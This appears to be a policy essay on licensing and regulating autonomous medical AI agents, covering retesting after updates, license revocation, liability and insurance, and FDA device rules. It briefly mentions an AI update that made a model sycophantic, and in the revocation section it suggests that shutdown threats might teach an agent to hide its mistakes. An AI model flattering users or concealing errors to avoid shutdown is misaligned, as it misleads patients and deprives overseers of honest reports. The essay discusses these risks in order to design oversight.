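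Even with good notice, the retirement of a base model can affect many licensees at once. If eight companies use the same model and its developer withdraws it in June, all eight need to retest by then, and the examiners will be busy. The companies could share tests of the new model's medical knowledge, but each would still have to test its own instructions, tools and safeguards with the new model.

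Contracts also don't help with changes the developer makes by accident. The nightly run of stored cases is useful here too, because it would show a change in behavior even if no one had announced it.

### Which updates should need a new test

The simplest rule would be to retest every version in full. This is easy to enforce, since any edit changes the fingerprint that ties the license to the software. But it requires as much testing for a corrected spelling mistake as for a new base model, and it discourages repairs. If the company learns that its agent mishandles a drug interaction, the rule would keep the faulty version in use, and patients at risk, for the six weeks doctors spend testing the correction.

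#### Retests for material changes

A regulator could instead require a retest only when a change is material. The EU's AI Act works roughly like this for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many medical devices. These systems need a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the act's requirements, before they go on the market and again after a "substantial modification". For many medical devices, an outside body takes part in the assessment.

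A change counts as substantial if the original assessment didn't foresee it and it affects whether the system still meets the requirements. A change to the purpose the system was assessed for also counts. A clinic that rewrote the renewal agent's instructions to let it start patients on new drugs would be changing the agent's purpose. The act would then treat the clinic as the system's provider, with the duties the developer had before. For systems that keep learning after release, changes the provider set out in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial.

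It is hard to know whether a change affects compliance before testing it. The company usually makes that judgment first, and it has a financial reason to decide that a change is minor. It may also make an honest mistake. OpenAI said that each change in its April update had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have caused the problem.

Small changes can also add up. A rule might allow any release whose detection rate for serious cases is at most half a percentage point below the previous version's. After 22 such releases, an agent that once caught 90% of serious cases might catch only 79%, without any release breaking the rule. Each release should be compared with the last version that had a full review, not the previous release.

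#### Changes approved in advance

The FDA lets makers of AI medical devices get some changes approved before they make them, through a predetermined change control plan. The agency published its guidance in December 2024 and, as National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) notes, issued the current version in August 2025. If the FDA regulated the blood-pressure agent as a device, the process would go roughly like this:

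1. The company describes the specific changes it plans to make. It might want to accept readings from new models of home blood-pressure cuff and to retrain its chest-pain filter on more patients' messages.
2. For each change, it writes a protocol that covers the data it will use, how it will retrain the software, which tests the new version must pass, and how it will release the update and inform users.
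3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.
4. It submits the plan as part of its application to market the device, and the FDA reviews the two together.
5. When the company later makes one of the changes, it follows the protocol. If the new version passes, the company can release it without another application.
6. If the version fails, or the change falls outside the plan, the company can't rely on the plan and may need a new submission.

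The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) divides the plan into three parts: the changes, the methods and the assessment of the changes' impact. Manufacturers can use these plans on all three of the agency's main routes to market, which cover devices ranging from those that resemble an existing product to the riskiest new ones. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also covers labeling and quality-system duties and includes a flowchart for deciding whether a change still needs a new submission.

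This suits the home cuffs very well, since the company knows what will change and can say what would count as success. It suits a new base model badly, because the company can't describe a model its supplier hasn't built yet and can hardly assess its risks. A licensing board could go further than the FDA and approve a test instead of a change, so that any new base model could go into use once it passed. That would be quick, but the board would be relying entirely on a test it wrote before seeing the model. OpenAI's release tests missed sycophancy because nobody had thought to include it, and a plan written two years earlier would be more likely to have such gaps.

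### Twenty-six releases a year

The main argument against retesting every release is cost. A company that releases a new version every two weeks has 26 releases a year. If each one needed 30,000 reviewed cases to show a serious error rate below about one in 10,000, doctors would have to review 780,000 cases a year. At two minutes each, that is 26,000 hours, or 13 doctors working full time. At $150 an hour, it would cost $3.9 million.

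An agent that makes 20,000 renewals a month couldn't meet the rule with real patients. It makes 240,000 renewals a year, and doctors would have to review more than three times that many cases. Collecting the 30,000 cases for one version would take six weeks, and by the time doctors had finished reviewing them, three newer versions would be waiting.

The company can greatly reduce the work by replaying old cases. It stores 30,000 cases that doctors have already reviewed, runs each new version on them, and asks doctors to look only at those where the decision has changed. If 2% have changed, doctors review 600 cases per release.

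| Rule | Reviews a year | Doctors' time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 new cases for all 26 releases | 780,000 | 26,000 hours |
| 30,000 new cases for four major releases, 500 for each of the other 22 | 131,000 | About 4,400 hours |
| Replay of 30,000 old cases for all 26 releases, with review of the 2% that changed | 15,600 | 520 hours |

When the new version makes the same decision as the old one in a case that doctors found safe, the doctors have effectively already reviewed that decision. The company should also run the old version twice, because an AI system can give different answers to the same case, and some of the 2% may be unrelated to the update.

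Replay is limited because the conversations have already happened. If the new version asks a patient about dizziness and the old one didn't, the record contains no answer. If the new version stops asking, the record still contains the answer, and the agent looks better informed than it would be with a real patient. Simulated patients could supply the missing answers, but they have their own problems. Replay also can't show how the agent would handle a drug that came out last month. And if the company keeps adjusting its agent until it does well on the same 30,000 cases, good results on those cases will mean less and less, as they did for pilots who rehearsed the same stall. The regulator should hold some cases back and replace them regularly.

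Partial release deals with some of this by giving the new version to a few real patients first. It works well for faults that affect many people, such as a filter that suddenly refuses ordinary requests. But 1% of this agent's patients over two weeks is about 100 people, and even if none of them experiences a serious error, the true rate could still be 3%. OpenAI's trial with a small group of users also went well, partly because people tend to like being agreed with. A two-week trial would also miss harms that take months to appear.

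A workable rule would require different checks for different changes. Every release, however small, would go through replay and a short partial release. A new base model, a wider list of drugs or a higher level of autonomy would require another full review by doctors, which would be feasible two or three times a year for this agent. An urgent safety fix could go out at once and be tested afterward, provided the company could quickly go back to the previous version if the fix made things worse.

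Returning to the previous version isn't always possible. That version may depend on a base model that its developer has retired, or may contain the security hole that the update closed. Going back also doesn't undo what the agent has already done. In the three days that OpenAI took to start withdrawing its update, the blood-pressure agent would have sent out about 2,000 prescriptions, some of them for 90 days of pills. Someone would have to contact those patients, and could find them only if the record of each prescription showed which version had issued it.

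## Suspension, revocation and liability

A company can often fix a bad update to an AI agent by going back to the previous version. If it can't or won't, the state has to decide whether to stop the agent. A state can suspend or revoke a doctor's license, and the threat of either lasts for the doctor's whole career. An agent has no career, so it isn't obvious what revoking its license would achieve beyond switching it off.

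### What revocation does

When a medical board revokes a surgeon's license, it stops her from harming more patients. It also gives other surgeons a reason to be careful, warns hospitals that might have hired her, and officially tells her former patients that she did wrong.

Software that runs on a company's own computers is much easier to stop than a surgeon, who may go on operating for months while a board investigates. A company can turn its agent off in minutes, and if the company refuses, pharmacies that check the license registry can reject the agent's prescriptions. Stopping an agent quickly also matters more, because it handles cases much faster. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day sees about 2,500 during a six-month investigation, while the blood-pressure agent, at 20,000 renewals a month, processes 2,500 renewals in about four days.

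Deterrence carries over less well to agents. A surgeon is careful partly because she could lose an income that took her a decade of training to earn. An agent has no income, and threatening it with a shutdown in its instructions might only teach it to hide its mistakes. So the threat of revocation has to deter people instead. It should worry a startup whose only business is renewing prescriptions. A large firm that earns 1% of its revenue from medicine has much less to fear, and the developer of the base model may lose only one customer. A hospital that used the agent would have to go back to its old staffing, which would be inconvenient but not disastrous. If the startup is about to run out of money anyway, the threat may not deter anyone who could have prevented the harm.

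A warning can be more useful for software than for people. If a surgeon in Ohio keeps damaging bile ducts, hospitals in Texas learn nothing about their own surgeons. If an agent in Ohio misses kidney failure because of a weakness in its base model, every company that uses the model needs to know. The database of disciplined models that Bressman and colleagues propose would help here, especially since it would also include each model's corrective action plan, according to Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*

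Blame is the hardest part of professional licensing to transfer to AI agents. A patient who has had a stroke may want a person to answer for it, and banning one version of a renewal agent would feel more like a product recall. Nonalgorithmic's objection to the Cicero Institute's act is that it would license a company, leave the decision to software and shield the only physician involved. The act does require each company to name a Designated Responsible Official, who certifies its reports and receives legal papers. It doesn't bar that person from holding the same post elsewhere after a revocation, but a state could add such a ban, which would put at least one person's career at risk.

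### California's driverless-car permits

The fullest example of a state withdrawing permission from an AI system comes from California's regulation of self-driving cars. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which allows the public to use the cars. Companies also need permission from the California Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers.

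Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), took eight years to get through these stages. It received its first testing permit in June 2015, its driverless testing permit in October 2020 and its DMV deployment permit in September 2021. In June 2022 the commission let it charge for driverless rides in parts of San Francisco during limited hours. On August 10, 2023, the commission voted 3–1 to let Cruise and its rival Waymo offer rides throughout the city at any hour.

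Less than eight weeks later, on October 2, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her 20 feet. Cruise met with the DMV the next day. According to the suspension order, Cruise's staff showed a video that ended when the car first stopped, and they didn't mention the dragging. The DMV learned about it from another agency and then asked for the full recording.

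The California DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on October 24, 2023, with immediate effect. According to its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the department had determined that the cars were not safe for the public's operation and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. It also found that Cruise's conduct made testing an unreasonable risk and required immediate action. The suspension had no end date, and Cruise had to meet the department's requirements to get the permits back. The company kept its permit for testing with a safety driver. It had five days to challenge the decision, Times of San Diego reported.

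Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide within days of California's suspension, although Arizona, Texas and Florida had not suspended it. In November it recalled 950 cars for a software update, and its chief executive resigned. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and a habit of treating regulators as opponents. The company later paid the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) $1.5 million under an order that also required a plan to improve its crash reporting, according to CarPro. It also admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, according to Claims Journal (2024). Cruise cars returned to public roads in May 2024 with human drivers. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

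The fines can't have mattered much to GM, which had put more than $10 billion into Cruise. Losing permission to operate clearly mattered, though GM also had commercial reasons to give up on an expensive business with a strong competitor. Other companies would at least have noticed that hiding a crash could do a company more harm than the crash.

The DMV took 22 days to stop cars that Cruise could have parked in an hour, largely because the department didn't know what had happened. A medical regulator would also depend on companies for information, since they hold the records of what their agents did. Public Citizen's *State Medical Boards Should Oppose AI-Enabled Prescription Renewal Systems* asks boards to require records of what information a system relied on, what it recommended and how a clinician responded. Companies could also send a copy of these records to an independent archive every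 night, so that nobody could withhold part of them from the regulator.

Being able to turn off an agent in minutes is of little use if the officials who see the danger don't have the power to order it. In the Cruise case, the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) notes that the DMV and the commission had overlapping authority over the cars. The city had asked the commission to make the cars meet safety requirements before authorizing their expansion, but it couldn't block the expansion itself. Utah's medical licensing board was in a similar position when it asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot.

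### Traffic tickets for a fleet

Most bad driving doesn't justify suspending a whole company. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, near San Francisco, stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn but couldn't write a ticket because the car had no driver. Since July 2026, a California law has let officers issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must pass it on to the DMV.

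The notice puts the violation on somebody's record, but the state can't judge that record as it would judge a person's. A California driver can lose his license after collecting four points in a year, and an ordinary moving violation usually counts as one. A fleet of 1,000 robotaxis that each cover 50,000 miles a year drives about as much as 4,000 ordinary motorists, so four violations a year would be an excellent record. Regulators need to look at violations per mile, or errors per renewal for a medical agent. They also need to look for repetition, because 50 cars that make the same illegal turn at the same junction probably share one fault.

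When self-driving cars share a fault, the company has usually issued a recall and updated their software while the cars stayed on the road. In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars because they sometimes drove past stopped school buses. Austin's school district had counted 19 such incidents since the start of the school year, including five after Waymo said it had updated the software. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could show that it had solved the problem. That restriction seems sensible for a fault that occurs only around school buses, and it would leave most passengers unaffected.

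### Ending care for 60,000 patients

Suspending an AI agent that renews prescriptions may leave a patient with nobody else to renew hers, particularly if she uses the agent because her town has no doctor. That makes suspension more disruptive than it is for a robotaxi, whose passengers can take another taxi.

If the blood-pressure agent makes 20,000 renewals a month for 90 days each, it has about 60,000 patients, and about 670 of them run out of pills every day. Suppose the state revokes the license and human doctors who have never seen these patients' records take over, spending ten minutes on each renewal. The work would take about 110 hours a day, or 14 full-time doctors.

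The Cicero act partly addresses this problem by requiring every applicant to submit a plan for insolvency, revocation or leaving the market. The company must name a custodian for its patients' data, transfer all of it within 72 hours, and set aside money for the transfer. If the company doesn't carry out the plan, the state can seize its bond and do so itself. But the detailed requirements cover data and money, and the act doesn't specify who would renew patients' prescriptions. At $150 an hour, 14 doctors cost about $16,700 a day, so the minimum bond of $50,000 would pay for three days of their work.

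A better plan would name a clinic or telehealth service that had already agreed to take the patients, and would give it access to their records in advance. Pharmacies could extend prescriptions by 30 days in the meantime. Another company's agent might take over some of the work, provided it didn't have the same fault.

The regulator could also restrict a license instead of revoking it. Depending on the fault, it might stop the agent from taking new patients, withdraw its authority over one group of drugs, or require a doctor to approve each renewal. The Cicero act allows for probation and restricted licenses. It treats every such penalty as a contested case under the state's administrative procedure act, with written findings and a right to go to court. That could take months, though many states let agencies suspend a license in an emergency before the case is decided.

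An immediate stop makes sense when the agent is more dangerous than its absence. Let $p$ be the proportion of renewals in which the fault causes serious harm, $u$ the proportion of patients who would go without treatment if the agent stopped, and $h$ the proportion of those untreated patients who would come to serious harm. Stopping the agent reduces harm if

$$p > u\,h$$

For example, suppose the fault harms one patient in 1,000 (all the numbers here are invented). If stopping the agent left 10% of patients without their pills, and 1% of those were seriously harmed, stopping it would do as much harm as leaving it on. If a good continuity plan cut the untreated share to 1%, stopping it would do only a tenth as much harm. A state that neglects continuity may therefore find that suspending a dangerous agent would do too much harm, and the company will know this.

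### Systems that come back, and systems nobody can recall

Software is easier to disguise than a surgeon, whose fingerprints stay the same even if she changes her name after losing her license. A company whose agent has lost its license could sell the files to a new company, which could edit a few instructions and apply for a license under another name. The edit would change the software's digital fingerprint, so a registry might not recognize the agent.

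The Cicero act would catch some of these cases. It requires criminal background checks on the company's official, its medical director and anyone who owns 10% or more of it. An owner with no criminal record would pass these checks even if their last company lost its license. The act also bars companies with pending disciplinary cases from getting a license based on one from another state, but a new company has no disciplinary history.

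A regulator could require applicants to state under oath where their software came from, including its base model and any earlier licenses, and to name the people who ran those earlier products. If an agent had lost its license for missing kidney failure in 40 patients, the examiner could also test every new applicant on those cases, lightly disguised. An agent that failed on the same patients for the same reasons would look suspicious whatever its name was, but if it handled them correctly, it might have been fixed and would deserve a full new examination rather than a permanent ban.

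Suspension and revocation are harder to enforce for models with open weights. Once a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, no authority can get every copy back. If a dangerous flaw turns up, the developer can publish a warning and a corrected version, but people can keep running the old one.

Licensing has always had this problem with people, though. A board that revokes a surgeon's license can't remove her knowledge of how to operate, so it relies on hospitals not to give her an operating room. A state can likewise control open models at the point of deployment, where the agent interacts with patients, pharmacies and insurers. The Cicero act doesn't require a license merely to develop or own a model, but it prohibits offering a covered clinical service without a license or knowingly helping someone else to do so. The New York chatbot bill takes a similar approach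 to liability. It covers whoever owns, operates or deploys a chatbot but excludes outside developers that merely license the underlying technology (Yolin, 2026).

Suspending or revoking an AI agent's license works reasonably well for prescriptions, because a pharmacy can refuse to fill them, but it does almost nothing to stop someone from asking a model on their own laptop whether their chest pain is serious.

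### Who pays when a patient is hurt

Licensing can prevent future harm but doesn't compensate anyone already harmed. When AI only assists a doctor, the law still mostly holds the doctor responsible. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports that most legal experts consider the professional responsible for the final decision. As these tools improve, courts might also find doctors negligent for ignoring them, so a doctor could be sued for following the AI or for overruling it.

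Contracts can push more of the risk onto doctors. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama lawsuit over a patient's death, involving a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. But Martin Hilbert, a professor who studies algorithms, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are now concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does.

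The AMA's liability brief, released on October 29, 2026, divides responsibility according to "each party's authority, access to information, and ability to prevent or mitigate harm", as quoted by Nonalgorithmic. It holds developers responsible for what they design and build, health systems for where and how they use it, and physicians for the clinical judgment they can meaningfully exercise. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's argument that doctors shouldn't have to stand between AI and patients when so much of its development and use is outside their control. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the brief also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, which are contract terms that make one party cover another's losses.

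In November the AMA went further and called for laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product used as intended injures a patient. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA wants that organization to be responsible for harmful errors. Doctors have an obvious interest in this, but the principle is sound for an agent that works alone, because suing a doctor who never saw the case wouldn't make the next case safer.

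Bressman and colleagues reach a similar result differently, by proposing to move liability to developers as a system's autonomy grows. *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* notes that EU law doesn't scale liability to a system's declared autonomy, although in 2017 the European Parliament urged lawmakers to take autonomy into account.

To see how the American proposals differ, suppose a clinic's laboratory starts reporting kidney function in different units, and the clinic doesn't tell the company that runs its renewal agent. The agent misreads the result and renews a drug that damages a patient's failing kidneys.

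| Proposal | General rule | Who would probably pay here |
|---|---|---|
| Bressman and colleagues | Developers become liable as autonomy grows, but clinicians and institutions remain liable for riskier functions | The developer, if the license let the agent renew this drug alone |
| AMA brief | Each party answers for what it controlled and could have prevented | Mainly the clinic, and also the developer if the agent should have noticed an impossible result |
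| Cicero act | The licensed company owes the patient a professional duty | The company that operates the agent, with a cap on some damages during the provisional stage |

The AMA's rule should prevent the most harm, because it gives each party a reason to fix whatever it controls. It is also the hardest for a patient to use, because she would have to find out about the laboratory's units before she knew whom to sue, and the clinic and the developer could spend years blaming each other. Public Citizen warns in its letter that some vendors write broad protections for themselves into their contracts and that patients struggle to get the records they need. A state could combine the two approaches by letting her claim all her damages from the licensed company, which could then recover the clinic's share under the AMA's rule.

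The Cicero act's damages cap is harder to defend. It applies only to companies in substantial compliance with the act and doesn't limit compensation for costs such as lost wages and medical bills. But a retired patient has no wages to lose, so much of her claim may be for pain and suffering, which the act caps. The cap also applies during the provisional stage, when the company knows least about its agent's mistakes and most needs an incentive to look for them.

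### Could insurance replace the fear of losing a career?

Doctors' insurers pay most malpractice claims, though premiums in some states and specialties can exceed $100,000. A model bill from the AMA would also stop patients from pursuing an insured doctor's personal assets unless the doctor acted maliciously or fraudulently. Doctors still dread being sued, because insurance doesn't spare them the worry or the damage to their reputations. The AMA (2020) cites research that found claims took an average of 20 months to close and estimated that an average physician spends nearly 11% of a 40-year career with a claim open.

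A company is under less of this pressure, so its insurer would have to supply it. The insurer could charge more for a risky agent, insist on monitoring, or refuse to cover a new version until someone had tested it. The Cicero act requires every applicant to show proof of malpractice insurance, so a company that no insurer would cover couldn't get a license.

Without insurance, a small company may have too little to lose. Suppose a safeguard costs $c$ a year and removing it adds a yearly chance $q$ of a disaster that costs patients $D$. If the company's assets are $A$, it can't lose more than that, so it has a financial reason to keep the safeguard only if

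$$q\,\min(D,A) > c$$

Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million a year, and removing it adds a 10% yearly chance of a shared fault that injures 300 patients at $500,000 each, or $150 million in all. The safeguard is well worth having, because it prevents $15 million a year in expected harm. But a company with $10 million in assets can lose no more than that, so removing the safeguard adds only $1 million a year to its expected losses, which is less than the safeguard costs. If an insurer covered the whole $150 million and priced the risk correctly, removing the safeguard would add about $15 million to the annual premium, and the company would keep it.

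The amount of cover is therefore crucial. Under the Cicero act, insurance should match what human specialists carry and reflect the number of patients, but its example is $1 million per incident and $3 million in total. That may suit one surgeon, but shared among 300 injured patients, $3 million is $10,000 each. With so little cover, removing the safeguard would add only about $300,000 to the premium, so the company would still save money. The act deals better with harm that appears late, because it requires cover to continue after the company closes, until a year after patients can no longer sue.

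Liability coverage for agents is also hard to price, because insurers have decades of claims from surgeons and very few from autonomous agents. Insurers also rely on claims being mostly independent, as they are among doctors, but companies that share a base model could all make enormous claims in the same week. An insurer would need large reserves for that, and some may prefer not to offer coverage. In late 2025 several American insurers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies.

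Insurers also respond to claims, which cover only a fraction of the harm. If only 30 of the 300 injured patients connected their injuries to the agent, expected claims would fall from $15 million to $1.5 million a year. Even a fully insured company would then save money by dropping its $2 million safeguard, and its insurer would have no financial reason to object as long as the premium covered the claims. A regulator who knew about the other 270 patients could still suspend the license.

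## Regulating the agent as a product instead

Manufacturers have long sold products in which a single mistake can injure thousands of people. Takata's airbag inflators contained a chemical that could deteriorate in heat and humidity and then explode too violently. More than a dozen carmakers had installed them, and the US recall covered about 67 million inflators. Regulators responded to this correlated failure by tracing the inflators, warning the cars' owners and making manufacturers pay for replacements.

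Under a product-safety approach, a regulator approves a design for a stated use and holds its maker responsible for defects. Product-safety rules have always dealt with many identical copies that share the same faults. They also allow for new versions, and they penalize the maker because penalizing a product would have no effect. In these respects they suit software better than licensing does. The stated use is hard to define, though, because an agent may have to deal with anything a patient brings up.

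### How the FDA authorizes medical software

If the blood-pressure agent went to the FDA, its maker would go through roughly five stages:

1. **Intended use.** The maker states what the software does, for which patients and in whose hands. Software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease is a device under federal law unless an exemption applies.
2. **Risk class.** Class I is for low-risk devices such as tongue depressors, Class II for moderate-risk ones and Class III for high-risk ones such as pacemakers. The class largely determines the route. In a 510(k) submission, the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A De Novo request is for a new type of device with low or moderate risk. Class III devices usually need premarket approval, which demands the most evidence.
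3. **Evidence.** The maker submits its design documents, hazard analysis and test results. It may also need a clinical study.
4. **Quality system.** The company must control how it designs, changes and tests the software, and how it handles complaints. Hunt, Dai and Abràmoff (2025), in *Evaluating commercial multimodal AI for diabetic eye screening*, list 18 common rules and standards for makers of medical software, on subjects from cybersecurity to testing whether people can use the device safely.
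5. **Reports after sale.** The maker must report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused, usually within 30 days. It must also report many of its recalls and corrections.

In 2016, Congress exempted some software from regulation as a medical device if it gives clinicians information without overriding their judgment. The FDA narrowed this exemption in 2022, then loosened parts of it in January 2026. Gottlieb (2025), who ran the FDA from 2017 to 2019, argued in *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* that the 2022 version could classify nearly any AI in a medical records system as a device. Developers would then leave out useful features to avoid review. But he wants the exemption only for tools that don't make autonomous diagnoses or treatment decisions. Even under his approach, an agent that renews prescriptions on its own would need review.

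### An eye test without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness. Early treatment usually prevents this, but many patients never see an eye specialist. In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, software that looks for the damage in photographs taken at a primary care clinic and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the images. No similar device existed, so the FDA reviewed it through the De Novo pathway and put it in Class II.

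It was intended only for adults aged 22 or over who had diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and it worked with one model of camera. If the pictures were good enough, it either referred the patient to an eye care professional or recommended another test in 12 months. It did not look for glaucoma or any other eye disease.

The trial behind the authorization enrolled 900 people at 10 primary care sites. Clinic staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures after about four hours of training. Specialist photographers then took more detailed images of the same eyes, and a reading center in Wisconsin graded them without knowing the software's results. The trial produced usable data for 819 people.

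| Reading center's verdict | Software referred the patient | Software said to retest in a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy | 173 | 25 | 198 |
| Mild or no retinopathy | 65 | 556 | 621 |

The software caught 87% of the patients with the disease and correctly cleared 90% of the others, exceeding the company's preset targets of 85% and 82.5%. About 4% of the patients it cleared and advised to return in a year did have the disease. This was much better evidence than a licensing exam could provide, because the software was tested on real patients and run by the kind of people who would later operate it.

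The standard was also higher than the one for doctors in an important respect, since no medical board checks how many cases of retinopathy an eye doctor misses. Hunt and colleagues cite studies in which ophthalmologists, judged against a similarly strict reference, detected only 30% to 40% of cases, a rate at which a medical device would fail. The comparison ignores false alarms, however, and Abràmoff founded the company that makes IDx-DR.

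Two rival products, EyeArt and AEYE-DS, have since gained clearance for the same job, and Medicare pays for such tests. But Hunt and colleagues report that even the most widely used medical AI devices reach fewer than 1% of the patients who could benefit. They had expected other autonomous systems to follow quickly, but few have.

Cost is one likely reason. Studies of this quality reportedly often cost tens of millions of dollars, and the eye trial had the advantage of studying a common disease. For a condition that affects 1% of patients, a trial would need about 20,000 people to find 198 cases. A primary care agent would have to recognize hundreds of conditions, many of them much rarer.

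### Software in an aircraft

Aviation regulators want to know both how software works and how well it performs. Most airliner software follows DO-178C, a 2011 standard that the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept.

Engineers first work out what would happen if the software failed. Software whose failure could cause a crash is Level A and must meet 71 objectives, while software whose failure would have only a minor effect is Level D and must meet 26. Engineers then write detailed requirements, trace each piece of code back to a requirement, and test every requirement. At Level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if a warning should sound when the speed is low and the flaps are up, one pair of tests changes only the speed and another changes only the flaps.

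The standard relies on this discipline because testing alone could never be enough. Regulators generally want catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing that would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

A neural network that recognizes runways fits these methods poorly. Its behavior comes from millions of weights, and no engineer can trace one of them to a requirement. The code that runs the network contains few decisions, so a handful of pictures might exercise all of it without showing how the network performs in fog. Nobody can write a complete description of what a runway looks like, so the training pictures serve as part of the requirements. If they include no snow-covered runways, the requirements have a gap that no document shows.

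EASA's answer is to examine the training as closely as the code. In a 2024 concept paper, it asked developers to define the conditions in which a system may operate, show that the training data covers them, and test whether the system works on data that wasn't used in training. The paper covered AI that assists people or works alongside them, but not AI that acts alone. In November 2025 EASA proposed its first formal guidance on trustworthy AI and took comments until February 2026.

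The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI in aircraft starts with low-risk uses and separates systems that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning. One of its principles is to avoid personifying AI and to treat it as a tool for which people remain responsible. The FAA, which also licenses America's pilots, has therefore chosen to treat AI as part of the aircraft, although it has not yet had to approve an AI that replaces the captain of an airliner.

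### Whether a device can have a broad use

The case for licensing assumes that AI agents exercise open-ended judgment, which a single product review cannot cover. Device makers have found two ways to avoid this problem.

One approach is to keep the learned part of the system from making the decision. The FDA cleared an app from UpDoc on December 23, 2025, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*. Adults with type 2 diabetes talk to the app by voice or text, and it gives them their next insulin instructions. A language model handles the conversation, but a fixed algorithm calculates the dose under a plan set by the patient's doctor, according to the law firm Steptoe. The FDA classed the app as a drug-dose calculator, and the company's submission included no clinical testing, according to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*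 (2026).

The official position on this device is confusing. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI. Perhaps the department doesn't count a device if its language model isn't involved in dosing.

The blood-pressure agent could work the same way, with the model filling in a form and fixed rules deciding on the renewal. Innolitics points out that the main danger here is that the model extracts the wrong facts. It might record a patient who says "I think I took it last night" as having taken it. The form also limits what the rules can take into account. If it has no field for the patient's voice, the woman with sudden acne and a deepening voice still gets her cream, even if the model has learned what those signs can mean.

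The other way is to add uses one at a time. Hall (2026), in *FDA Clears CT-Based AI Triage Platform from Aidoc*, reports that the FDA cleared software for abdominal CT scans with 14 separate indications, all on one base model. The 11 new ones had an average sensitivity of 97% and specificity of 98%, according to the company's figures in AuntMinnie's *Aidoc secures new FDA clearance for CT triage system*. The clearance is broad, but it covers only those 14 indications. The software only helps decide which scans get attention first, so a radiologist still reads them.

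Some devices have very broad uses. A company can sell a scalpel without listing the operations it is for, because a surgeon will decide where to cut. Product law allows such broad uses partly because licensed people supply the judgment. An agent that works alone has no licensed person to do this, which is the best argument for licensing the agent itself.

#### The FDA's 2026 discussion paper

The FDA now accepts much of this argument. In an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, it said that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for the usual testing (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). The agency is considering a "competency-based approach" that draws on how hospitals and boards evaluate doctors.

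Under this approach, the maker would first test the device's clinical knowledge, analysis and safety on benchmarks, then confirm the results in conditions closer to those of a clinic. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists options for this second step, including replaying real patients' cases, running the device silently alongside doctors, using actors as patients, and studying it in actual use. The maker would have to evaluate the finished device, not just the base model. Developers of base models could file confidential information about them with the agency, and device makers could cite it in their applications.

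The amount of evidence would depend on how independently the device acts, from giving information to full autonomy, and on how bad the consequences of a wrong output could be. The blood-pressure agent would be at the autonomous end of that range, and the severity of its possible errors would depend on its drug list. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that devices for patients may need tighter controls, because patients are less able to recognize a mistake.

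Another question in the paper is whom to compare these devices with. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) gives two options, a panel of qualified clinicians who agree on the right answer or a median clinician in practice. The choice could make a large difference. If the figures of 30% to 40% are right, and the FDA had compared the 2018 eye test with a median ophthalmologist, software that missed half of all cases might have passed on sensitivity.

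None of this is policy yet. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is not even draft guidance, and it doesn't address whether the agency would need new legal powers. In *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), Covington says it is unclear how the two scales relate to Classes I to III and expects formal policy to take months or years. The FDA may settle some questions earlier by authorizing particular devices, as it did with change control plans.

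The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterward. Lenz observes that it has offered to do this before but has been reluctant in practice. For an autonomous agent, this approach works only as well as the monitoring does, and rare harms can take months to show up in reports.

The paper has attracted more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In October the AMA asked for oversight in proportion to risk, consistent with its view that AI is a tool, not a practitioner. Provider groups also want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for how these devices perform, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales but warns that poorly calibrated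 rules could delay patients' access and deter investment (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026).

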